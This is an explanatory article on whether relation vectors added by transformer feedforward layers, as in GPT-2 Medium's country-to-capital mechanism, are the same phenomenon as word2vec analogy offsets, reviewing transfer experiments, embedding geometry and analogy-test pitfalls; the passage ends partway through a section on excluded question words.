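# Are relation vectors inside transformers the same thing as word-embedding analogy offsets?

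## What are the two kinds of vector, and what would make them the same?

Word embeddings and transformer language models both turn words into vectors, which are lists of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers that can be added, subtracted and compared. In 2013 researchers at Google released word2vec, a program that learns one vector for every word in its vocabulary. The difference between its vectors for "Warsaw" and "Poland" is roughly the same as the difference between those for "Beijing" and "China", so subtracting the vector for "Poland" from the vector for "Warsaw" and adding the result to the vector for "China" should give a vector close to the one for "Beijing".

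Ten years later, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, described something that looks very similar inside GPT-2 Medium, a transformer language model that OpenAI released in 2019. As the model works out the capital of Poland, one of its later layers adds a vector to a running state, which changes from predicting "Poland" to predicting "Warsaw". The three researchers added the same vector to a state that predicted "China" and got "Beijing". Adding the vector fails for many countries, but a vector that merely stored the word "Warsaw" would not have worked for China at all. Their title makes the comparison with word2vec outright, though in the text they claim only "at least a qualitative similarity".

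Researchers spent a decade finding out which analogies word embeddings get right, why, and how much the usual tests overstate their accuracy. Much of that work applies to transformers if the two kinds of vector are the same phenomenon, but it will create false expectations if they only look alike.

### Static word embeddings and the analogy offset

A static word embedding gives each word one vector for every sentence it appears in. "Bank" has the same vector whether the sentence is about rivers or money. Word2vec produces static embeddings, as does GloVe, a rival method from 2014.

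The version of word2vec that matters most here, the skip-gram model, learns by predicting neighbours. It passes through a large body of text and adjusts its vectors so that each word becomes a better predictor of the words around it. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, give every word *w* two vectors for the purpose, an "input" vector *v*(*w*) and an "output" vector *v′*(*w*). The probability that word *c* turns up near word *w* is then

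p(*c* | *w*) = exp(*v′*(*c*) · *v*(*w*)) / Σ exp(*v′*(*x*) · *v*(*w*)),

where the sum runs over every word *x* in the vocabulary and the dot stands for the inner product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. In ordinary use people keep the input vectors and throw the output vectors away.

No step in this procedure deals specifically with capitals. Yet when the same researchers projected their 1,000-dimensional vectors for countries and capital cities onto two dimensions, the countries fell on one side and the capitals on the other, and the lines joining each country to its capital ran in roughly the same direction.

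Write *a* for a word such as "Poland" and *a\** for the word that a relation yields from it, here "Warsaw". The first is the relation's argument and the second its answer. The analogy offset is the difference *a\** − *a*, and the regularity is that a second pair has nearly the same one:

*a\** − *a* ≈ *b\** − *b*.

The four word vectors form approximately a parallelogram, so we can estimate the fourth from the other three: *b\** ≈ *b* + (*a\** − *a*).

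Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, gave the examples that made analogy arithmetic famous. Paris − France + Italy comes out near Rome, and biggest − big + small comes out near smallest. The best-known example, King − Man + Woman ≈ Queen, came from slightly earlier work on the vectors of a recurrent neural network, a type of language model that predates the transformer. Analogy arithmetic therefore began in a language model, and word2vec produced more of it with less computation.

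The "≈" is often a poor approximation. On a test of 8,869 semantic and 10,675 grammatical questions, the best word2vec model in that paper answered 65.6 per cent correctly, under a scoring rule that takes the nearest word as the answer and excludes the words in the question. In one error, applying the offset from copper to Cu to uranium gave plutonium instead of uranium's chemical symbol. Averaging the offsets of ten example pairs, instead of using one, raised accuracy by about ten percentage points, which suggests that a single offset mixes the relation with other differences between the two words. For that reason, "the" offset for a relation often means an average over many pairs.

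### The vector inside a transformer

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The transformer looks up a vector for each token, called the input embedding. This is much like a static word embedding, since the same token always gets the same vector, but the transformer's layers then change that vector.

Each position in the text has its own running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer of GPT-2 contributes in two steps. Attention copies information from other positions in the text, and this is how the state at a question's last token comes to carry anything about Poland. The feedforward layer then works on each position separately, computing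 a vector from the state it finds there and adding that vector in. If *h* is the state before this second step and *o*(*h*) the feedforward layer's output, the new state is

*h* + *o*(*h*).

After the last layer, the model turns the final state *h* into a prediction. Every token *t* in the vocabulary has an unembedding vector *u*(*t*), and the inner product *u*(*t*) · *h* is that token's score, or logit (leaving aside a rescaling of *h* just beforehand). Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the exponentials gives probabilities. This formula has the same form as the skip-gram formula, but uses the final state in place of word2vec's input vector for a single word.

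Because layers only add to the stream, one can apply the unembedding early, at layer 12 or layer 18, and see which token the model would predict if it stopped there. The blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced this method as the "logit lens"; a plainer name is early decoding. Merullo and colleagues used it on a prompt that asks for the capital of Somalia, supplies Mogadishu, and then asks for the capital of Poland. In GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, the top token is "Poland" from layer 15 to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 on. The switch comes from the output of the feedforward layer at 19, which is the vector they transplanted.

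A relation vector is a vector that, when added to the residual stream, makes the model apply a relation such as country to capital. Unless otherwise specified, it is written by a feedforward layer. Interpreting such outputs in terms of tokens was already an established approach. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) had treated each feedforward output as an additive update to the model's distribution over the vocabulary in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*.

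Saying that a state "stands for Poland" means only that early decoding ranks "Poland" first. The state need not resemble the input embedding of "Poland", and it holds much else. The logit lens, as nostalgebraist warned, shows only some of what is going on, and it hardly works for some models. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, got no plausible intermediate predictions from it for BLOOM or GPT-Neo. BLOOM is one of the models in which Merullo and colleagues traced the switch from argument to answer, so their evidence is weaker for BLOOM than for GPT-2.

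### Which matrix holds the model's word embeddings?

Comparing a relation vector with an analogy offset requires word vectors from the transformer itself, which can come from either its input embedding matrix or its unembedding matrix. Some models, including GPT-2, use a single matrix for both, an arrangement called tied embeddings. Meta's Llama 2 models, released in 2023, use separate matrices. A copy of the 7-billion-parameter model's configuration file on Hugging Face has the setting for tied word embeddings at "false". A word like "Warsaw" therefore has two vectors in Llama 2 but only one in GPT-2.

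Both arrangements remain common. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2 among the small and medium models that tie their input and output embeddings, and DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo 2 among the models that do not.

When the input and output matrices are separate, they differ a lot. *Representational Capacity* (2026) reports that a token's two vectors are largely orthogonal in the untied models it examines, meaning that their inner product is close to zero. This difference could be superficial if one matrix is mostly a rotated copy of the other. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, using OLMo-1B, a small open model with tied and untied versions. They fitted the best rotation of the input matrix onto the output matrix, then the best linear map of any kind. The average cosine similarity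 between matching tokens (1 for the same direction, 0 for orthogonal vectors) rose from 0.01 to 0.44 with the rotation and to 0.57 with the unrestricted map. The matrices are therefore related, but the input matrix is not simply a rotated or linearly transformed copy of the output matrix.

They also asked which of the two a tied matrix resembles more. After a linear fit, the tied matrix matched the untied model's output vectors at 0.72 and its input vectors at 0.53. They think this is because the output layer sends much larger corrections to the shared matrix early in training. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3 family. The untied models arranged their tokens much like the other models in the family in the unembedding matrix, but not in the input matrix, which suggests that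 the two matrices behave differently.

This makes it hard to settle the question with GPT-2. Suppose a relation vector in GPT-2 lines up with the average capital-minus-country offset in the model's own embeddings. The layer could be reusing a regularity in how the model represents the words it reads. It could equally be pushing the state in the direction that raises the readout's scores for capitals and lowers those for countries. Because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and readout, both explanations predict the same cosine, and distinguishing them requires an untied model.

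### Five senses of "the same"

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) review the broader idea that networks represent concepts as directions in space. They argue that such a claim is well defined only if it specifies the model, the place inside it, the feature and the dataset. Comparing relation vectors with word2vec offsets requires the same precision, and also a decision about which property to compare. The two kinds of vector could share an operation, a direction, a range of relations, an origin in the training text, or a role in the computation, and they could share any one of these without the others.

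**Operation.** The analogy recipe adds the same vector to every argument. The fact that a transformer's layers add vectors doesn't show that they do this too. John Hewitt points out in an undated note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, that every sublayer adds a vector by design, and that this vector depends nonlinearly on the state the sublayer starts from. A feedforward layer could work as a lookup table, adding a vector for Warsaw when it detects Poland and a different one for Beijing when it detects China.

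It would support the identity if *o*(*h*) were close to one constant *r* for every country, or at least contained such a constant and owed its effect to it. Adding the vector from a "Poland" state to a "China" state tests this directly. The result should be Beijing if the vector is a constant for the relation, and Warsaw if it is a looked-up answer. It would count against the identity if the vector worked only for the country it came from, or if predicting the answers took a matrix as well as a constant, so that different arguments moved by different amounts. In word2vec, an offset that gives right answers is an adequate description of the relation, but it may not be the only one. *Rotate King to get Queen* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found that rotations can represent relations between static embeddings as well as constant offsets can, and a rotation does not move every word by the same vector.

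The direction of a word2vec offset cannot be compared directly with that of a relation vector in GPT-2. The two spaces have different numbers of dimensions, and even with equal numbers the axes would not correspond. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate a transformer's whole residual stream, along with every matrix that touches it, and leave its behaviour unchanged. A researcher must either fit a map from one space to the other or, more simply, compare the relation vector with offsets between the transformer's own token vectors.

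Analogy offsets do exist in a transformer's token embeddings. *Mech Interp Puzzle 2*, a post about one language model, reports that the average country-to-capital difference accounts for 18.58 per cent of the variance in the differences for countries left out of the average, compared with 0.25 per cent for a random vector. The post adds that this is well below what one would expect from real word2vec.

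A high cosine between the offset and the relation vector would be evidence that they share a direction, but what counts as high depends on the baseline. In the 1,024 dimensions of GPT-2 Medium, two random vectors typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so 0.2 is far from chance but also far from identity. The country-to-capital vector should also match its own offset better than it matches the offset for, say, past tenses. It would be stronger evidence if the model still answered "Beijing" when the offset replaced the relation vector in the residual stream. If both vectors produce the right answer but their cosine is near zero, that would be evidence against a shared direction. The result can also depend on how one measures angles. Work that Lee and colleagues review proposes a "causal inner product" for unembedding vectors, which makes concepts that can vary independently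 orthogonal, and a cosine computed that way may differ from the ordinary one.

**Range.** Static embeddings handle some relations well and others badly. According to the same survey, GloVe scored 75 per cent on an early analogy test and under 30 per cent on a larger and more varied one. If relation vectors in transformers are the same thing as analogy offsets, they should succeed and fail on the same relations. Merullo and colleagues found early evidence of this. In their tests the mechanism appeared only for one-to-one relations, and static embeddings also tend to fail on relations that aren't one-to-one.

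Matching lists are fairly weak evidence that the two kinds of vector are the same, because almost any method can handle an easy relation. A mismatch is more informative. If a single added vector handles a relation in a transformer, but no offset handles it in a static embedding trained on comparable text, that would show that the two kinds differ. The test has to measure what the added vector does, not just whether the transformer answers correctly, since a transformer may well produce a country's official language by some other mechanism.

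**Origin.** Both kinds of system learn from which words appear near each other, by fitting exponentiated inner products to text. Elhage and colleagues make the link exact in the limiting case of a transformer with no layers, only an embedding and an unembedding. The best such a model can do is approximate the log-probability of each token given the previous one. They compare this with Levy and Goldberg's 2014 finding that many early word embeddings amount to factorizations of a matrix of log-likelihoods.

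A real transformer has many layers on top of that, so a shared origin doesn't guarantee that the two vectors have the same cause. If they do, both should depend on the same statistics, getting cleaner as countries and their capitals occur together more often in the training text. If relation vectors formed for pairs whose co-occurrence statistics are too weak for a static embedding to learn the relation, they would need another explanation.

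Word2vec never uses its analogy offsets. Training adjusts vectors so that words predict their neighbours, and no step subtracts the vector for Poland from the vector for Warsaw. A person does that afterwards, using the finished vectors. A transformer, by contrast, adds the relation vector while it is computing its answer. The two kinds of vector therefore don't have the same role, if "same role" is read strictly.

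On a looser reading, the question is whether the transformer itself uses the regularity that people exploit by hand in word2vec. Answering it requires intervening on the model, because an offset can be present in the embedding matrix without any layer using it. If removing the vector that the feedforward layer writes makes the model lose the answer, and inserting it elsewhere produces the right answer for a new argument, the model depends on that vector. If the model answers just as well without it, the vector may be real but play no more of a role in the transformer's processing than the offset does in word2vec's.

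## How does a feedforward layer apply a relation by adding a vector?

The vector that a feedforward layer adds to the residual stream is a sum of several thousand vectors. Examining these vectors shows how the layer could either apply a relation such as country to capital or get the same answers from a stored list of capitals.

### Value vectors

A feedforward layer has two matrices with a nonlinear function *f* between them. The layer takes the inner product of the incoming state *h* with each row *k*ᵢ of the first matrix, and *f* turns each result into a coefficient *m*ᵢ. Each coefficient then multiplies one stored vector *v*ᵢ from the second matrix, and the layer adds up the products:

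*o*(*h*) = Σ *f*(*h* · *k*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ = Σ *m*ᵢ *v*ᵢ.

Geva and colleagues call the *v*ᵢ "value vectors". They stay the same after training, so only the coefficients change from one input to the next. GPT-2 Medium has 4,096 value vectors in each of its 24 layers, but only a few of them get large coefficients on any one input.

A value vector raises or lowers the scores of the output tokens in a fixed pattern. Adding *m*ᵢ*v*ᵢ to the state multiplies the probability of token *t* by exp(*m*ᵢ *u*(*t*) · *v*ᵢ), before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Sorting the vocabulary by *u*(*t*) · *v*ᵢ therefore shows which tokens a value vector raises. Geva and colleagues did this for ten randomly chosen value vectors per layer in the smallest GPT-2 and asked graduate students to look for patterns in the top 30 tokens for each vector. One vector raised "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", and another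 raised "which", "whose" and "whom". About 37 per cent of the top tokens fitted some pattern, compared with 16 per cent for random vectors. The students probably missed some patterns because they saw the tokens without context.

The same group showed that a fixed vector can have much the same effect in many different texts. They picked ten value vectors that promote harmless words such as "safe" and "thank", and set their coefficients to 3 for every input. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic continuations, the share that were toxic fell from 58.5 to 30.8 per cent, though the model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

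The formula for *o*(*h*) is compatible with both a lookup table and a constant vector for the relation. In a lookup table, some coefficients would be large only when the state predicts "Poland", and their value vectors would raise the score of "Warsaw". With a constant vector, roughly the same coefficients would be large whenever a prompt asks for a capital. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), a study of how language models recall facts, found that feedforward layers boost many possible answers to a relation at once, which gives some support to the constant vector.

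Decoding a layer's whole output shows which tokens it raises, but these are much harder to interpret than the tokens raised by a single value vector. Excluding common function words and punctuation, Geva and colleagues could match only 11.8 per cent of the top tokens of GPT-2's layer outputs to any concept. To find out what an output does, one has to insert it somewhere else and observe the effect.

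### From "Poland" to "Warsaw"

Merullo and colleagues did this for three tasks. For capital cities, they asked about 248 countries and territories, each after one worked example. The past-tense task used 1,567 verbs in prompts like "Today I abolish. Yesterday I". The third task used 200 puzzles in which the model reads a list of coloured objects on a table and has to name the colour of one. The researchers studied only the capitalization in this task. If the worked example gives the answer "Silver", the model should turn the "brown" in the list into "Brown".

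Early decoding showed a similar sequence in all three. For the first dozen layers of GPT-2 Medium, the decoded tokens are nonsense. Then the argument becomes the top token, and later the answer replaces it and stays on top. In the Warsaw prompt, "Warsaw" becomes the top token at layer 19. The state still predicts "Poland" after that layer's attention has added its output, so the researchers could trace the switch to the feedforward layer. On a graph of the two words' ranks, the lines cross in an X. The researchers found the same pattern on average in the other GPT-2 models, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, counting only questions that the model answered correctly.

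The crossing from "Poland" to "Warsaw" depends on the answer being absent from the prompt, because attention can copy a word that is already there. When the researchers put "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" at the start, "Warsaw" ranked first at layer 16 and "Poland" never ranked first.

The crossing of ranks doesn't show how the model gets from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The model could be using a lookup table, or it could even work out "Warsaw" by another route while "Poland" happens to be readable along the way. Ranks can also hide changes in probability. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, plotted probabilities instead and found that the answer loses a lot of probability in the last layers of GPT-2, even where it stays ranked first.

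### Moving the vector to another prompt

The transfer test is the main evidence that the vector carries the relation. For capitals it goes like this:

1. Run GPT-2 Medium on the Warsaw prompt and save the output of the feedforward layer at 19.
2. Write a prompt that makes the model predict "China" without any hint that a capital is wanted. The researchers repeated three random words and the country: "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The obvious next word is "China".
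3. Run the model on this prompt, but discard whatever the feedforward layers from 18 to 23 compute and add the saved vector in place of each output. These are the last six layers, since the count starts at zero. Attention runs as usual.
4. Decode the state after every layer and note the rank of "Beijing".

"Beijing" becomes the model's top prediction. The prompt doesn't mention capitals, and the saved vector comes from a question about Poland, so neither contains the answer. The researchers then ran the same test on the rest of their countries. They ran equivalent tests for uppercasing and the past tense, with one saved vector for each. They also tried arguments of a different type from those in the original task: American states, words that aren't colours, and 128 irregular verbs.

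| Arguments | Typical rank of the answer, before and after | Answer in first place | No real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries and territories | 10th to 3rd | 21.3% | 37% |
| American states | 17th to 4th | – | 20% |
| Colour words, to uppercase | 5th before | 53.5% | 4% |
| Other words, to uppercase | – | – | 5% |
| Verbs, to past tense | 7th to 3rd | 7.8% | 19% |
| Irregular verbs, to past tense | 6th to 3rd | – | 22% |

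The ranks need careful reading because they come from averaging reciprocals, so first place counts as 1, second as 1/2, and tenth as 1/10. A few first places raise the average a lot, while a move from 1,000th to 100th barely changes it. If the average for countries is exactly third, the capitals that did not rank first average only about sixth or seventh.

However, I don't think the low rate of first places is strong evidence that the vector encodes the relation poorly.

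The repeating prompt makes "China" a very strong prediction, which the vector has to overcome. But the same method did only moderately better with a real question. When asked for a capital without a worked example, GPT-2 Medium tends to begin a full sentence, "The capital of Poland is", and gives the bare name of the capital only 5.6 per cent of the time. Putting the saved vector into layers 19 to 23 raised that to 33.0 per cent. Part of the gain may be a change of format, since the question already mentions capitals, but the result suggests that 21.3 per cent in a nonsense prompt is not far below the best this vector can achieve in any prompt.

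The 37 per cent of countries on which the vector had no real effect are a more serious problem. The top token was usually still the country and occasionally the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. Merullo and colleagues think that GPT-2 Medium never formed a strong link between some of the less common countries and their capitals. Consistent with this, the vector failed less often on American states, even though it came from a question about a country, perhaps because the list of 248 countries includes many small territories that English text seldom mentions. If this explanation is right, the vector can only bring out associations the model already has, and does not itself contain the knowledge of which city belongs to which country.

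Some failures come from the way GPT-2 divides words into tokens. It keeps "purple" as one token but splits "Purple" into "Pur" and "ple", so the uppercasing vector has to turn "purple" into "Pur", a fragment that begins many other words. The researchers found that the vector worked worse on 100 words whose capitalised form is split than on 100 whose capitalised form is a single token.

### One layer or six?

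The transfer test needed six layers to apply the relation, although early decoding makes it look as though a single layer does it. When the researchers replaced the output of just one layer, the answer rose in the ranking but did not reach the top, and it rose by about the same amount whichever layer from 18 onwards they chose. They infer that several late layers make similar updates one after another, and that layer 19 is only where the running total starts to favour "Warsaw" over "Poland".

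Adding the saved vector at six layers adds six times that vector to the stream, which no single layer of GPT-2 Medium does. If the six layers write similar vectors when the model answers a question about a capital, six copies of one of them reasonably approximate their sum. The vector's equal effect at every layer is evidence that they do, but doesn't establish it, because a vector could work equally well at all six layers even if some of them don't write it.

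The researchers also chose the range of layers by trial and error, and they compared the altered model with the unaltered one. The alteration removes six layers' own outputs and puts in the saved vector, so some of the rise in rank could come from the removal alone. They separated the two effects only for the uppercasing task.

### Taking the layers away

To test whether the model needs its late feedforward layers, the researchers made two versions of each task, one where the model has to recall something that is not in the prompt and one where it can copy the answer. For the coloured objects, the two versions differ by one letter. If the worked example uses "Silver", the model must produce "Brown", which the prompt doesn't contain, and if it uses "silver", the model can copy "brown". They then deleted feedforward layers from the top of the model downwards, measuring accuracy as they went.

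Accuracy fell much faster when the model could not copy. Removing 24 of BLOOM's feedforward layers (39 billion of its 176 billion parameters) lowered accuracy by 17 points on the version of the coloured-objects task that allowed copying, and by 73 points, to 1 per cent, on the version that did not. All six models showed the same pattern, for both capitals and colours. The BLOOM result is useful because it does not rely on early decoding, which gives poor readings for that model.

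But deleting whole layers removes every value vector in them, including any lookup tables, so the result shows that late feedforward layers matter for recall, not that they work by adding a constant. Putting the vector back is more informative. With roughly the top third of its feedforward layers deleted, GPT-2 Medium got 4.5 per cent of the uppercase answers right. Replacing each missing output with the saved uppercasing vector raised this to 29.5 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the intact model. Subtracting the vector instead reduced accuracy to zero. One fixed vector, the same for every colour, therefore restored most of the accuracy lost by deleting the layers. Uppercasing a word is a much simpler relation than matching a country to its capital, and there is no equivalent figure for capitals.

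### Does it happen in other models?

Merullo and colleagues published these results in 2024 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. They studied only GPT-2 Medium closely, because finding the right vector and layers took manual work. When they repeated the transfer test on GPT-J, uppercasing worked very well, the past tense gave a weaker effect, and the capital-cities task improved only very slightly. They suggest that GPT-J may solve those tasks in a less general way, or that they may have picked the wrong layers. These explanations have very different consequences for the comparison with word2vec, and the experiment doesn't show which is correct.

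The closest follow-up is by Lv and colleagues, who used 15 countries in 15 differently worded prompts. In GPT-2 small they found the same crossing, with the country appearing at layer 9 and the capital overtaking it at layer 10. They tested how much of a feedforward output stays the same across prompts, but did not move vectors between prompts. They fitted the output as a constant vector plus a weighted sum of the attention outputs and the incoming state. Replacing the feedforward outputs with the fitted ones had little effect on the average score of the correct capital, which was 13.08 in one version of the model and 13.15 in the other.

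At layer 10, the constant part pushed the state away from the country and towards the capital. When projected onto the plane containing the two words' unembedding vectors, it had a cosine of 0.946 with the direction from country to capital. The whole output, projected the same way, reached only 0.361. In GPT-2 Medium the constant part scored 0.661 at its best layer, in GPT-2 Large 0.821, and in Llama-2-7B 0.882 and 0.772 at two layers. These scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because a plane has only two dimensions. For a single pair of words, a random vector would exceed 0.661 about a quarter of the time and 0.946 about a tenth of the time.

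Their study also found that one attention head in GPT-2 small, besides copying the country to the end of the prompt, already turns some countries into their capitals, so the feedforward layer does not apply the relation alone. In OPT-1.3B, a model from Meta, on a prompt asking for the capital of England, the constant part at layer 20 pushed the state from "England" towards the word "not", as in "the capital of England is not". Its cosine with that direction was 0.778, compared with 0.1 for the direction from "England" to "London".

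Nobody appears to have rerun the transfer test on a model from 2025 or 2026. In *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) extracted the vector again and plotted the result of adding it to a country, which landed near the capital. But they too used GPT-2 Medium, and their paper is mostly a theory of how training could produce such a vector.

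Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems*, tested a related claim on six newer models, among them Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-32B and Gemma-3-27B. They gave each model pairs of countries and capitals and took the 30 directions along which its states vary most. Along the best few of these directions, a weighted sum of the country's state and the separator's state, plus a constant, accounted for 96 per cent of the variance in the capital's state in Llama, 89 per cent in OLMo and 92 per cent in Gemma. When they shuffled the capitals, it accounted for only about 1 per cent. This shows a linear relationship in a small part of the space, but it doesn't show that a feedforward layer adds the constant, or that the constant would work in another prompt.

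*MicroLens* (2026), which describes a tool for tracing internal states through Gemma-3-4B, gives a reason to be careful with early decoding. Its prompts ask for the capital of the state or country that contains a given city. For "the capital of the state containing Dallas", decoding at the last token shows Texas before Austin, much as GPT-2 Medium shows Poland before Warsaw. But swapping Texas for another state at that token, at layer 25, left the answer as Austin, so the model was not using the state that could be decoded there. For cities outside the United States, with one of the tool's two decoding methods, the country did not appear before the capital in 77 per cent of cases. These questions take an extra step, from city to state, so they do not directly test the Warsaw mechanism, but they show that a crossing like the one in GPT-2 Medium cannot replace a transfer test.

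In the closest recent transfer experiment, *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) transferred a change of entity instead of a relation. They replaced one entity in a question with another, such as one piece of software with another, and recorded how the states halfway through the model changed. They then added that change to a question about a different property of the same entity. In small Qwen and Llama models, this predicted the effect of actually making the swap with 45 and 49 per cent less error than assuming no effect. But most of this success came from a shift common to both questions. The added change did not reliably move each question towards its own answer, which it should have done if the model simply added an entity vector to a relation vector.

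## How does adding one constant vector select the right word?

In the transfer test, a vector from a question about Poland made GPT-2 Medium answer "Beijing" for China. If the vector is the same for every country, it can't determine whether the model answers Beijing or Warsaw, because it raises each city's score by a fixed amount whichever country the prompt mentions. The same puzzle arises in word2vec, where adding Warsaw − Poland to the vector for China gives a point near Beijing, even though Warsaw − Poland doesn't involve China.

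### Two parts of a score

In both cases the choice comes from the vector that receives the constant. If a transformer layer adds a constant *r* to the state *h*, the logit of token *t* becomes

*u*(*t*) · (*h* + *r*) = *u*(*t*) · *h* + *u*(*t*) · *r*.

The term *u*(*t*) · *h* is the score the token would have had without the constant, and it depends on the country. The term *u*(*t*) · *r* is the same for every country. If *r* favours capitals in general, it gives them all a push of roughly equal size, which leaves the gaps between them as they were. Warsaw can then finish ahead of Beijing only if the state already favoured Warsaw over Beijing, even while both scored far below "Poland". The push lifts the capitals as a group above the countries, and the state decides which capital is on top. (GPT-2 rescales the final state before computing the logits, but this divides all of these scores by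 the same number and so hardly affects their order.)

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, derived the same split for static embeddings. To answer "*a* is to *a\** as *b* is to what?", the usual method looks for the word *x* whose vector has the highest cosine with *b* + *a\** − *a*. If every word vector has length 1, that cosine is

cos(*x*, *b* + *a\** − *a*) = (*x* · *b* + *x* · *a\** − *x* · *a*) / ‖*b* + *a\** − *a*‖.

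The denominator is the same for every candidate *x*, so only the numerator affects the ranking, and each inner product in it is a cosine. Analogy arithmetic therefore selects a word that is close to *b* and *a\** and far from *a*. For the capital of China, that means a word similar to "China" and "Warsaw" but not to "Poland".

Closeness to *b* corresponds to *u*(*t*) · *h* in the transformer. Closeness to *a\** minus closeness to *a* is *x* · (*a\** − *a*), which corresponds to the push *u*(*t*) · *r*.

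### A vocabulary of four words

A vocabulary of four words in three dimensions can show this. The first coordinate is −1 for countries and 1 for capitals, the second marks anything Polish, and the third marks anything Chinese. The state is the vector for Poland, and the last three columns give the logits when different amounts are added to its first coordinate.

| Word | Unembedding vector | No push | Push of (2, 0, 0) | Push of (0.8, 0, 0) |
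|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | (−1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Warsaw | (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |
| China | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Beijing | (1, 0, 1) | −1 | 1 | −0.2 |

The vector (2, 0, 0) equals both Warsaw − Poland and Beijing − China. Adding it to the state for Poland puts Warsaw first. Warsaw leads Beijing by 1 in every column of the table, because the lead comes entirely from the Polish coordinate of the state. Adding the same vector to the state for China puts Beijing first, with a logit of 2 to Warsaw's 1.

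With the shorter push, Poland stays first and Warsaw is second. A transformer with these logits would give the wrong answer, but the standard word2vec test would count this as a success because it excludes the word in the question and picks the highest-scoring word that remains. Warsaw needs a push of more than 1 to overtake Poland, but just over 0.5 to overtake China, which is enough when Poland is excluded.

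The example also shows why a constant can't supply facts that the vectors lack. If Warsaw's vector had no Polish coordinate and was just (1, 0, 0), Warsaw and Beijing would tie at 1 after the full push. The constant would still move the state from countries to capitals, but Warsaw's vector would have nothing linking it to Poland.

GPT-2 Medium seems to link a country to its capital before the vector is added. When Merullo and colleagues ran their nonsense prompts through the unaltered model, the right capital typically ranked about tenth out of 50,257 tokens, although nothing in the prompt asked for a capital. This typical rank is an average that gives extra weight to the best cases, but it still means that for many countries the model's state already distinguished the right city from nearly all the others.

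### How much does closeness to the argument do?

In real static embeddings, the usual method relies heavily on closeness to *b*. Levy and Goldberg tested this with skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia. The usual method correctly answered 62.7 per cent of the Google test, the question set released with word2vec. They then tried a rule that uses only direction, choosing the *x* for which *x* − *b* points most nearly the same way as *a\** − *a*, however far *x* is from *b*. Accuracy fell to 14.5 per cent. Levy and Goldberg explain that for "man is to woman as king is to what?", this rule tends to find female words that need not be royal.

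*Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) tested a baseline that drops the offset and returns the nearest neighbour of *b*. It got 70 per cent of the plurals right, because the nearest word to a singular noun is often its plural. Even subtracting the offset got 45 per cent. Across the whole test, the full method scored 60 per cent and the nearest neighbour only about 24, so the offset does contribute. How much it contributes depends heavily on the relation, and a high score on plurals is poor evidence for a plural direction.

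Linzen also ran the questions backwards. The method was right 90 per cent of the time going from well-known capitals to their countries, but only 53 per cent of the time going from country to capital, which is the relation in the transformer experiments. The offset is the same vector with its sign reversed, so the difference must come from the words around the target. Linzen suggests that some categories of word have more crowded neighbourhoods than others.

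Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, measured the effect of closeness. They used the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, and sorted its 98,000 questions by the cosine between *b* and the right answer. With GloVe vectors, accuracy was 1.3 per cent where that cosine was below 0.1 and 85.5 per cent where it was between 0.8 and 0.9. Word2vec vectors gave almost the same figures. Part of the difference could be because close pairs also belong to easier relations, such as plurals and verb endings, but we would also expect this pattern if adding the offset is rarely enough on its own to select the right word.

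Closeness can also outweigh the offset and produce the wrong word. For "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", Levy and Goldberg's vectors gave Mosul, a large Iraqi city, instead of Iraq. Iraq was ahead by 0.034 on the part of the score that comes from the offset, but Mosul was ahead by 0.124 on closeness to Baghdad. The same imbalance appeared with verbs, where errors with the right verb but the wrong ending were over ten times more common than errors with the right ending on the wrong verb.

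Levy and Goldberg multiplied the cosines instead of adding them, so that no single one could dominate. This raised accuracy on the Google test from 62.7 to 66.7 per cent. A transformer cannot do this at the readout, because each word's logit is the sum of its match with the state and the push from the constant vector, as in the original method.

LRCos, a method developed by Drozd and others in 2016 and tested by Rogers and colleagues, treats the two parts of the score separately. It trains a classifier to recognise the category of the answer, such as words for women, and then looks for a word that belongs to that category and is close to *b*, without using an offset. On BATS it scored 44.3 per cent, compared with 26.1 per cent for the usual method. So closeness to *b* and a good test of category membership are enough to solve many analogies, and the offset may succeed largely because it acts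 as a rough category test.

### The words left out of the search

The paper that introduced word2vec mentions the exclusion rule only in parentheses: "we discard the input question words during this search". The rule has a large effect on the scores, although it looks harmless because nobody would answer "Poland" when asked for the capital of Poland.

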